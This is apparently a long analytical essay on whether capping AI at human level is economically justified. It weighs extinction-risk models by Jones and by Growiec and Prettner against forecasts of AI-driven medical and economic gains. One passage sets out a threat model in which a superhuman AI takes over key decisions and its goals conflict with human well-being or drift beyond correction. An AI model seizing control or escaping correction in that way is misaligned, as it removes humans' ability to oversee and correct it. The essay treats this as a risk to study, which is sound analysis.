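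In this formula, γ is the curvature parameter, and the constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead.

Another year of AI puts u(c) at risk with probability δ. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

v(c) = g ÷ δ, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ [c × u′(c)]

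The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A 40-year-old American has about 40 years left, so if that life is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. This is about six times average consumption, so v starts at about 6. If the AI brings 10% growth (g) and a 1% yearly risk of extinction (δ), g ÷ δ is 10, and the planner should run the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. The best running time is T* = ln(c*) ÷ g, where c* is consumption when v reaches 10.

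| Curvature parameter | v(c) | Consumption when the AI stops | Running time | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 years | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 years | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 years | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, however rich people already are, so the planner has a reason to keep pursuing growth and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7. Even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better, and few people would risk much for that gain.

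The yearly risk matters just as much. At 2%, g ÷ δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature. The cutoff is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Below that, under logarithmic utility, a less dangerous AI can lead to a higher total risk. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, for example, the planner would run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", so the model can't be used to decide whether to stop AI, but it does show that two people who agree about the danger can still disagree completely about what to do.

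Rich and poor people would also disagree about how long to run the AI. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 1%, someone who consumes half the US average would want it to run for about 11 years, while someone who consumes twice the average would never want it switched on.

### Why longer lives raise the acceptable risk

AI might also help people live longer. Jones adds this in a second model, in which introducing AI carries a single risk of killing everyone and the planner decides whether to introduce it at all. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones adds up everyone's well-being over time, including that of people not yet born, and discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births. When γ is 2, the value of the future is

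7 ÷ (0.01 + m) − 1 ÷ (0.01 + m + g)

where m is the yearly death rate. The highest acceptable risk is one minus the value without AI divided by the value with it.

| Future | Value | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | |
| AI brings 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| AI brings infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate | 458 | 29% |

Halving the death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk about sixfold, and faster growth contributes very little of that increase. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, the acceptable risk would still be 26%. Extra income has diminishing marginal utility, whereas an extra year of life adds the full value of living that year. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units".

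The economic argument against a cap therefore depends mostly on medicine. If doctors could halve the death rate without superhuman AI, the acceptable risk would fall back to about 4%. If AI cut the death rate to the 0.07% a year that Bostrom expects, the acceptable risk would rise to about 50%. That is still far below the 97% in Bostrom's go/no-go test, mainly because Jones discounts the later centuries.

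One of Jones's results seems to contradict the case for waiting on behalf of future generations. When he discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk from an AI that halves the death rate rises to about 90%. This is partly because the model holds birth rates constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones finds that doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%.

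Both figures also rest on the assumption that the planner must introduce AI now or never. Binder's model shows that a planner who cared that much about the future would gain far more by waiting for a safer launch. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall, and that his limits apply once it can fall no further.

### Paying for safety

Governments could also spend money to make AI safer without delaying it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts by comparing AI to the Covid pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by reducing economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and the pandemic was much shorter than the decade or two in which AI might cause a disaster.

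Using the value of a statistical life gives a larger number. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of US GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones then adjusts for how much the spending would reduce the risk. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

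Some spending is worthwhile whenever

ξ × T × W > 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years available. W is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the example, the remaining life of an average American will be worth about 120 years of consumption when the danger arrives, so W is 120 × 1% × ½, or 0.6. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk were 0.1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best plan would be to spend nothing.

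Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk and the effectiveness of spending to reduce it. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations and at least 1% in 65% of them. These results exclude future generations. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raises the average to 18.4%.

These results support spending much more on safety research, but they have little bearing on a cap. Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway, so the spending costs people only money, which has diminishing marginal utility. A delay can also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. By the formula in his earlier paper, with γ at 2, postponing a nearly safe AI by one year does as much harm as an extinction risk of 0.2 percentage points if AI only speeds up growth, or about 0.65 percentage points if it also halves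 the death rate. Spending cannot always substitute for a delay, though. Some safety research may have to wait for earlier results, and nobody knows whether researchers could make good use of several percent of GDP.

Wolfers brought Jones's argument to a wider audience in his September 2026 essay *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* He compares AI safety to airbags and suggests that spending 1% of GDP, more than $300 billion a year, would be conservative. The comparison fits safety spending better than it fits a cap, because a cap would delay the benefits of more capable AI, while adding airbags doesn't delay the use of a car.

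Wolfers discusses slowing down in his follow-up, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026). His producer asked whether adding guardrails would mean being willing to lose America's huge economic bet on AI. Wolfers answered that people should be more comfortable with losing it. The money invested amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth, while he puts the possible gains and losses from powerful AI in the quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. Valuing each of the 8.3 billion people now alive at $10 million gives a total of $83 quadrillion, so at least the lower end of his range is reasonable.

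His comparison is a good answer to anyone who opposes a cap because investors would lose money. It doesn't show that people would lose little from a delay, because the longer and healthier lives that Wolfers hopes for are also worth quadrillions.

### Growiec and Prettner's stricter limits

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that people should accept almost no risk. They study an AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. They think it would produce explosive growth only if it took over the main decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise limit growth.

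They divide the path to disaster into four steps. Such an AI must arrive (probability p₁) and take control (p₂). Its goals may then conflict with human well-being from the start (p₃), or they may fit at first but go wrong later without anyone being able to correct them (p₄). The probability of doom is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of doom is 19%. Growiec and Prettner calculate what chance of doom a planner acting for humanity should accept in return for faster growth, but do not try to estimate the true chance. The results below assume 30% growth after a takeover, 1.75% growth without one, and a discount rate of 3%.

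| Curvature parameter | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | If extinction is certain, the earliest acceptable date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

(The paper's text gives the third figure as 0.0028%, but its results table has a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

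Growiec and Prettner also consider a risk that rises as the economy grows and then levels off. With a curvature parameter of 1.5, the planner should accept this risk only if it never exceeds about 0.009% a year. They prefer parameter values above 1 because most studies of individual behavior find such values. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety and that giving up this kind of AI may be better than accepting a risk nobody can remove.

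Their limits are much stricter than Jones's, mostly because of an assumption about how good life is today. In their formula, life is no better than death when consumption equals 1. Their results match a starting consumption of about 47,000, which looks like dollars per year. If so, the formula treats life as worth living on anything above about one dollar a year.

That assumption makes life today almost as good as it could ever be, so AI can improve it very little. With a curvature parameter of 1.5, it implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones derives a value of six years from what people pay for safety. Using Jones's figure in the same calculation raises the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 0.28% to about 16%. At a curvature of 2, the limit rises from 0.001% to about 8%. Growiec and Prettner also leave out longer lives, and including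 them would raise the limits further.

Their result is therefore weak evidence that people should refuse nearly any risk. The conclusion about safety spending is better supported, since Jones reaches a similar one with a much lower value of life. Growiec and Prettner advise caution in interpreting their result, because a person's preferences about income over time may not show what risks humanity should take.

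### Learning before committing

Uncertainty about the danger can be a reason to go slowly. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, whose work Jones summarizes, show that delaying a technology with large benefits and large costs can be best if the costs are hard to reverse.

Suppose, for example, that a technology has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it would bring 1 unit of benefit a year for 50 years. If it is unsafe, it would do 4 units of harm a year over the same period, or 200 in total. Suppose also that a year of research would reveal whether it is safe.

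| Choice | If people can withdraw it after a year | If they can never withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 44.6 | 25 |
| Study it for a year, then decide | 44.1 | 44.1 |

Adopting the technology now is better if people can withdraw it later, because a mistake then causes only one bad year. Waiting is much better if they cannot, and extinction is the extreme case of an irreversible mistake. But waiting has no advantage if people learn nothing in the meantime, which is roughly what Barnett expects from a pause.

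Regulators could also require tests before release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study a combination of testing and official approval, which they think would let society benefit from AI while reducing its dangers. A tax on expected harm would work in theory, but limited liability makes it less effective, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Developers may also rate their systems as safer than others do.

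Acemoglu now doubts that superintelligence is the main danger. In an October 2026 exchange collected in Joshua Gans's *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), he argues that AI companies may instead be creating "distorted intelligence", and that the right policies depend on which kind of intelligence people face. If he is right, a cap at human level could leave much of the danger in place because it would still allow distorted intelligence.

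### What the models leave out

Neither Jones's 2023 paper nor Growiec and Prettner's lets the planner wait while research lowers the risk. The yearly risk never changes in Jones's first model, and the probabilities are fixed in advance in most of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios. The risk limits in both papers are therefore the most a planner should accept when the only alternative is to do without the technology. A planner who could make the launch safer by waiting should usually insist on a lower risk. Bostrom's acceptable risk similarly falls from 97% to 18.6% once people can choose the launch date.

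The models also assume that everyone shares the gains. Wolfers expects an unregulated market to give most of the wealth to the owners of whatever remains scarce, who could be a few people or a single monopolist. If marginal utility falls quickly, more wealth for people who are already rich adds almost nothing to total welfare. The models then overstate the benefit of higher incomes, although cheap medicine could still reach everyone.

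Jones points out that his model also leaves out any extra loss from extinction itself. Its planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. A planner who thought extinction was worse would set stricter limits. A LessWrong commenter found the same omission in Bostrom's go/no-go test.

The hardest problem is how to value life. Economists infer the value from small risks that people face often, such as driving or working on a building site. A 5% chance of dying is 500 times as large as a 1 in 10,000 chance, and at $10 million a life, avoiding it would be worth $500,000, more than most people could ever pay. Nobody has ever bought or sold protection against human extinction, so there is no market price to check the calculation against.

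Even a correct limit might not guide the decision to launch such an AI. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make that decision. They think these people have shown unusually little fear of existential risk, and that competition could push them to accept even more risk.

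## How soon superhuman AI could reduce deaths

The economic case against a cap rests mostly on longer lives, so it depends on how soon superhuman AI could extend them. If it cut deaths within months of its launch, even a short delay would leave many people to die who could have been saved. If treatments took decades to reach patients, most people who are old today would die before they arrived, with or without a cap.

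### A century of medicine in ten years

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay, makes the best-known case for a fast effect. He imagines an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can direct laboratory work through a computer, and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts that biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. His list of likely results includes preventing nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that he didn't use a rigorous method to produce the list.

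Much of the essay is about what would slow such an AI down. Amodei names five limits: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. A scientist waiting for cells to grow, for example, gains little from being more intelligent. But he expects such an AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, such as by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments.

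Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up because he thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools, such as gene editing or new kinds of microscope. The same people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some came much later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defense system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Many of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI scientists could pursue hundreds at once. Amodei still doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

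The CRISPR example is good evidence that smarter researchers would discover more. But scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut chosen DNA sequences, and regulators didn't approve the first CRISPR treatment, for inherited blood disorders, until eleven years later. An earlier discovery would have led to an earlier approval, but it wouldn't have shortened the eleven years between them.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His earlier forecast counted from the arrival of powerful AI, but this one counts from the time of writing, so the cures would come between 2031 and 2036. At the industry's current pace, a drug that entered its first human trial on the day he wrote would finish development in about 2036. His forecast therefore requires much faster trials, unless developers are already testing most of the cures.

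### From idea to patient

A new drug must pass through a series of steps, and more intelligence would help with some far more than others. The trial figures in this table come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Step | Typical time | Share that fails | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target in the body | Years to decades | No reliable figure | Probably a great deal |
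| Design a molecule and test it in animals | 2.6 years from first synthesis to first human test | No reliable figure | Speed up design, replace some animal tests |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20 to 100 people | Several months | 30% | Avoid some failures |
| Phase 2: first test of whether it works, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 67% | Avoid many failures, if it finds better targets |
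| Phase 3: large test, 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 70% to 75% | Shrink the trial, if the drug works very well |
| Approval | 6 to 10 months | About 10% | Speed up the paperwork |
| Manufacture and worldwide use | Often 5 to 10 years | Varies by country | Improve logistics |

The 2.6 years come from *A Guide to In Silico Drug Design*, which also gives nearly seven years from the first human trial to an application for approval. More recent figures are longer. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives a median of 8.9 years for all of clinical development in 2024, and IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives ten years for 2025.

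Part of that decade is spent recruiting patients and waiting between trials, rather than observing patients. Recruitment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. By the IQVIA Institute's count, the gaps between trials had shrunk from 32 months in 2022 to about 17, though they grew again in 2025. AI could plausibly reduce both delays by finding suitable patients and preparing each trial while the previous one is still running.

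Speeding up only the laboratory work would achieve much less. If AI eliminated the 2.6 years before human testing but the ten years of trials stayed the same, the total time would fall by only a fifth.

Cutting the failure rate could matter more. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) found that 80% to 91% of the drugs that entered human trials since the 1960s never reached the market. The FDA's figures imply that about 94% fail in the three phases. If each drug has a 10% chance of success, developers must test 22 to have a 90% chance that at least one works, but if each has a 50% chance, four are enough. This calculation assumes that drugs succeed or fail independently, but if researchers have misunderstood a disease, all the drugs based on their theory may fail.

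Filipova and colleagues attribute 77% of failures to biology, mainly drugs that proved unsafe or ineffective. An AI that predicted the human body's response better than animal tests do could prevent many of those failures. Several of these researchers belong to groups that campaign against animal experiments, and in *Six decades of evidence* they answer a critic who attributes much of the failure to poor trial decisions and economics. But other evidence also suggests that animal tests predict human responses poorly. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of drugs for acute injuries, counts 83 tested in rodents and only three approved as new drugs for the same use.

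Biologists have learned an enormous amount over the past six decades, yet developers now get about 80 times fewer new drugs per dollar of research than they did at the start of that period, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. This suggests that a lack of knowledge isn't the only limit on the supply of new drugs. It doesn't prove that more intelligence would fail to increase the supply, since some of the decline may reflect stricter rules and the difficulty of improving on existing drugs.

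New treatments can take years to reach patients after approval. Jankowski points out in *Amodei skipped deployment timeline* that US insurers can take two or three years to cover a new treatment and that doctors adopt it gradually. A year after regulators cleared the first Covid vaccines, more than half of the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had. Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even those countries within five to ten years.

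### What AI-designed drugs have achieved

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Its developer, Takeda, tested it in nearly 3,000 patients in Phase 3. In a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% of those taking an existing drug, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA should decide in March 2027. Zasocitinib's status as an AI drug is disputable, because its discoverers combined machine learning with conventional physics simulations. It would also save few lives, since psoriasis rarely kills.

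Rentosertib is a better test of what AI can do, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the drug's target and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. In a Phase 2a trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters at the highest dose and fell by 20 with the placebo, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*. That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and the trial mainly measured safety.

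Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. The trial will follow 320 patients in China for 52 weeks, according to 王's (2026) news report, *50亿美元！AI制药最大单笔融资诞生*. If recruitment takes the industry's usual 16 months, the last patient will finish around the start of 2029, about seven years after the drug's first human trials. AI may have made the early work much faster, but the trials have still taken years.

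Bristol Myers Squibb tested admilparant, another drug for the same disease, in about 1,255 adults. Johnson (2026) reported in *ALOFT-IPF* that the lower dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity over a year, but the higher dose's effect did not reach statistical significance. Few people would have predicted that result, and it shows why regulators want large trials even when the theory behind a drug is sound.

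In two analyses, drugs developed with AI did well in Phase 1 trials but only about as well as other drugs in Phase 2. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives a Phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-assisted drugs at small companies, well above that of comparable drugs. They did no better than the comparable drugs in Phase 2, and too few had gone through Phase 3 to compare. An earlier Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, which ProMarket describes, found a success rate of 80% to 90% in Phase 1 and about 40% in Phase 2, the latter close to the industry norm.

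AI has so far been better at designing safe molecules than at working out what causes a disease. This is an improvement, but most promising ideas fail in Phase 2 trials, and there is little sign yet that AI has changed that. The AI-designed drugs tested so far also came from older, weaker systems than today's, and newer systems haven't had time to produce clinical results. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in November and was still preparing its first drugs for human trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

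### Could trials take one year instead of ten?

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and measuring a benefit that small takes a huge study. He expects a drug with a large effect could go from start to finish in about a year, which would leave time for several attempts within a decade.

The statistics support him. Suppose a disease kills 20% of patients within a year. A trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group to reliably detect that a drug cuts this to 18%. If the drug cuts it to 10%, about 200 are enough, and if it cuts it to 2%, fewer than 50. Smaller trials also enroll their patients much faster.

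Even a treatment for ageing might not need decades of testing. In rich countries, about 2% of 70-year-olds die each year. If a treatment halved that rate, a two-year trial with about 1,100 people in each group would probably detect it. But such a trial couldn't show whether the effect would last for fifty years, and each further attempt would take another two years. Amodei therefore puts more hope in reliable biological markers of ageing, which would show within months whether a treatment was working. Nobody has yet proved that any marker can do this. Amodei admits that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within ten years, people might not know it by then.

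Amodei's best example of speed is the Covid vaccines. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, and regulators cleared it less than a year later. Amodei thinks two months of testing could have been enough. But the vaccines had two unusual advantages: infections were so common that trials produced results within months, and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew those results. Trials of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would take longer, and its early manufacturing would be publicly funded only if governments chose to do so.

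Safety testing is harder to speed up. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, that side effect could still affect 1 person in 1,000. That risk might be acceptable in a drug for dying patients, but a treatment for ageing would go to billions of healthy people and could harm millions of them at that rate. Regulators would have good reason to allow it first for the old and the very ill, and wait before allowing it for everyone else.

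A reader of Asimov Press objected that the slowness of today's trials does not matter, because a century of progress would change the methods too. The reader wrote that John von Neumann never discovered a drug, but his work on computers helped others discover many. This is a fair warning against assuming that medicine will keep its present methods. But von Neumann's contribution took decades to reach patients, so the example does little to support a forecast of five to ten years.

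### What people die of

According to the World Health Organization, noncommunicable diseases cause about three quarters of deaths outside pandemics. Heart disease and stroke kill about 19 million people a year, cancer about 10 million and chronic lung disease 4 million. Injuries, including car crashes, suicide and violence, kill about 4.4 million. Most of the rest die of infections or of complications around birth.

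Curing a leading cause of death would lengthen lives less than people might expect. Most cancer patients are old, and a 78-year-old cured of cancer may die of heart disease a few years later. Demographers estimate that eliminating all cancer would raise US life expectancy by only about three years. The very large gains in Bostrom's model require treatments for ageing itself, which are also the hardest to test quickly.

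Medicine that already exists could prevent many of these deaths. Margaret Kruk and colleagues (2018) estimated in The Lancet that 15.6 million people in low- and middle-income countries died in 2016 of conditions that good health care or public health measures could have prevented or treated. That is about a quarter of deaths worldwide. Good health care alone could have saved 8.6 million of these people, 5 million of whom received poor care at a clinic or hospital.

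Governments and donors could save many of these people even under a cap. A new cure might not save them, because they are dying for lack of money, staff and working clinics. Superhuman AI might supply some of these by making countries richer or running vaccination campaigns better. But Amodei is less confident about economic development than about inventing cures, and the obstacles he mentions include corruption and distrust of treatment.

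### What longer life is worth

In *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated what Americans would pay for longer lives. They valued the rise in life expectancy during the twentieth century at more than $1.2 million for the average American alive in 2000, and a permanent 1% reduction in cancer deaths at about $500 billion for the United States.

Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair found in *The Economic Value of Targeting Aging* (2021) that slowing ageing is worth more than curing single diseases. Slowing it enough to add one year to US life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and adding ten years $367 trillion. People who age more slowly stay healthy as well as living longer. Each advance also makes the next one more valuable, because someone who is healthy at 90 has more reason to want to reach 95. This partly offsets the diminishing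 marginal utility that makes the results of Bostrom's model more cautious.

These values imply a rough cost of delay. Postponing a lasting benefit by one year loses about one year's interest on its value. At a discount rate of 3%, a year's delay would cost Americans about $1 trillion if superhuman AI added one year to life expectancy, and about $11 trillion, or a third of US GDP, if it added ten. Like Jones's figures, these estimates are based on what people pay to avoid small risks. They are also not evidence that the treatments are possible.

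### What a five-year cap would cost

Suppose that superhuman AI could eventually prevent 60% of the world's 62 million deaths a year, or about 37 million, and that its launch is certain to go well. We can then compare launching now with launching after a five-year cap.

If the full benefits began on the day of launch, the cap would lead to 186 million deaths (5 × 37.2 million). If the benefits grew steadily over twenty years, the total would be the same, because slower delivery only delays the losses, as in the earlier example of a ten-year cap.

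Let N be the number of deaths AI could eventually prevent each year, C the length of the cap, and f(t) the share of those deaths that it prevents t years after launch. The total loss is

N × ∫ [f(t) − f(t − C)] dt = N × C

This holds for any pattern of growth, as long as f(t) eventually reaches 1.

A bottleneck can reduce the total if work on it continues during the cap. Suppose superhuman AI needs one year to design a treatment for ageing, but regulators won't allow trials until researchers have proved a biological marker, which will take four years with or without a cap. Without a cap, trials start in year 4, when the marker is ready. With a five-year cap, superhuman AI launches in year 5 and trials start in year 6, so the cap delays the treatment by only two years. If the marker took six years or more, the cap wouldn't delay the treatment.

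| Assumption | Deaths in years 1–5 | Years 6–20 | After year 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benefits at launch | 186 million | 0 | 0 | 186 million |
| Benefits grow over 20 years | 23 million | 140 million | 23 million | 186 million |
| The same, but the marker takes four years | 1 million | 55 million | 19 million | 74 million |

(The last row treats the start of trials as the start of the 20 years and assumes that every treatment has to wait for the marker. The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

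A bottleneck therefore reduces the benefits lost to a cap only if people can work on it before superhuman AI exists. They can expand hospitals, recruit volunteers for future trials, simplify the rules and follow thousands of people as they age. But they can't start testing a drug that only a superhuman AI could design, so a cap delays that drug's trial by as long as it delays the AI.

At a 3% discount rate, the 186 million deaths in the first row count as about 173 million, and those in the second row count as about 130 million.

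The Phase 2 success rate of AI-designed drugs would be the best evidence of how soon the benefits could come. About 50 drugs would be enough to distinguish a success rate of 60% from the usual 40%, and that rise would show that AI was beginning to help researchers understand diseases as well as design molecules. If development time fell well below ten years, that would show that trials can speed up. For ageing, researchers would need to find a marker that changes soon after treatment, then confirm that people whose marker improved live longer. They could start that study now, with or without a cap.

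## Economic and scientific gains that a cap would and would not hold back

Superhuman AI could also make people richer and speed up research outside medicine. A cap would hold back only the gains that need more capable AI than today's, since businesses would go on finding uses for existing models. The size of that loss depends on how much AI will add to growth, and economists' forecasts range from almost nothing to the fastest growth in history.

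### Forecasts that add up tasks

Economists get the lowest forecasts by multiplying the share of the economy's work they expect AI to affect by the cost savings they expect on that work. The result is the predicted rise in total factor productivity, meaning the extra output from the same labor and capital.

Acemoglu used this method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) and estimated a rise of no more than 0.66% over ten years. According to MIT Sloan, he thinks businesses will find AI profitable for only about 5% of tasks in that time. Together, these figures imply an average saving of around 13% per task.

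In January 2026, Anthropic put the extra growth at 1.8 percentage points a year, more than ten times as high. Both estimates start from tasks that account for a little under a fifth of wages. According to *AI Economics* (2026), one reason for the gap is that Anthropic did not ask whether AI is worth using for each task. A paralegal who saves five minutes on a draft may lose that time setting up the tool and checking for errors. Anthropic reasoned that people who already use its model Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. When it allowed for Claude's failures and for new bottlenecks elsewhere, its estimate fell to between 0.7 and 1.2 points.

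Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a similar method to describe three possible economies in 2030, without judging which is likeliest. Their approximation is

productivity gain ≈ labor's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × gain on that work

In the middle scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. (The last number is a logarithm, equivalent to a 57% rise in productivity on the work in question.)

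| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with a world without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because businesses invest in more machines. All these gains are measured against a world with no AI, so a cap would hold back only part of them.

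*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closer to measuring the value of superhuman AI itself. Economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Morningstar reported that the median economist expected US growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 in that scenario, compared with 2% if AI progressed slowly. AI experts expected 5.3% in the rapid scenario. If a cap kept growth at 2% instead of 3.5% for ten years, the economy would end up about 14% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

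### Forecasts of explosive growth

Estimates that add up AI's gains task by task leave out the possibility that those gains build on themselves. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Acemoglu for setting aside the most important ways AI could raise productivity. Its main example is research, which it argues could double productivity growth if more scientific fields came to rely on heavy computing.

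*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews arguments that AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. A common threshold for such growth is 30% a year, which would double the world economy in less than three years. Standard growth models generally predict such rates once AI can replace workers in most or all tasks.

Today, an economy can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers, so each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output. If AI could do the workers' jobs, the economy could also add labor by building more machines. Suppose each machine produces output worth half its cost every year, and its owners spend half of that on new machines. The stock of machines then grows by 25% a year, minus wear and tear. If some of the machines do research that improves the next ones, growth keeps accelerating.

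The research group Epoch AI simulates this loop in *GATE* (2025). Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the new output pays for more computing. Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with models of this kind.

GATE lists several simplifications in its model. The model treats computing power as the key input and leaves out data shortages. It also assumes a single planner who invests in whatever way is best for society. Real investors don't know how AI will turn out and would probably build more slowly.

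Explosive growth also requires AI to take over nearly all tasks. Suppose tasks must be done in fixed proportions and people must still do a tenth of them. Even infinitely fast machines could then raise output only tenfold, once every worker had moved to that remaining tenth. This is why, in some models, growth stays at ordinary rates even when automation is almost complete.

A ten-year cap that prevented 30% annual growth would leave the economy less than a tenth as large as it could have been. But in the economic models that predict such growth, AI only has to be able to replace ordinary workers, not outperform the best experts. A cap at human level might therefore allow much of this growth, though a freeze at today's level probably would not.

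Past automation suggests a smaller but steadier loss. Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that, on a given task, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a gain of about a third, which would be forgone on every task that a cap leaves to people.

### Existing models are still spreading

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, or about 1.4% of all work. Their formula, with the middle scenario's gain per task, implies that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3%. If people used the same models everywhere they were suitable, the gain would be 3%, even without further progress in AI.

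Official statistics also show little effect from AI so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025* reports that US output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. In December, the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 2.4%, close to the 2.2% average since 1947. The bureau doesn't separate out AI's contribution, but Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw the first signs of it in the data available in March.

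Businesses often need years to reorganize around a new technology. Factory owners took about four decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and routines. AI is spreading faster than that, and near-daily use has more than doubled (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

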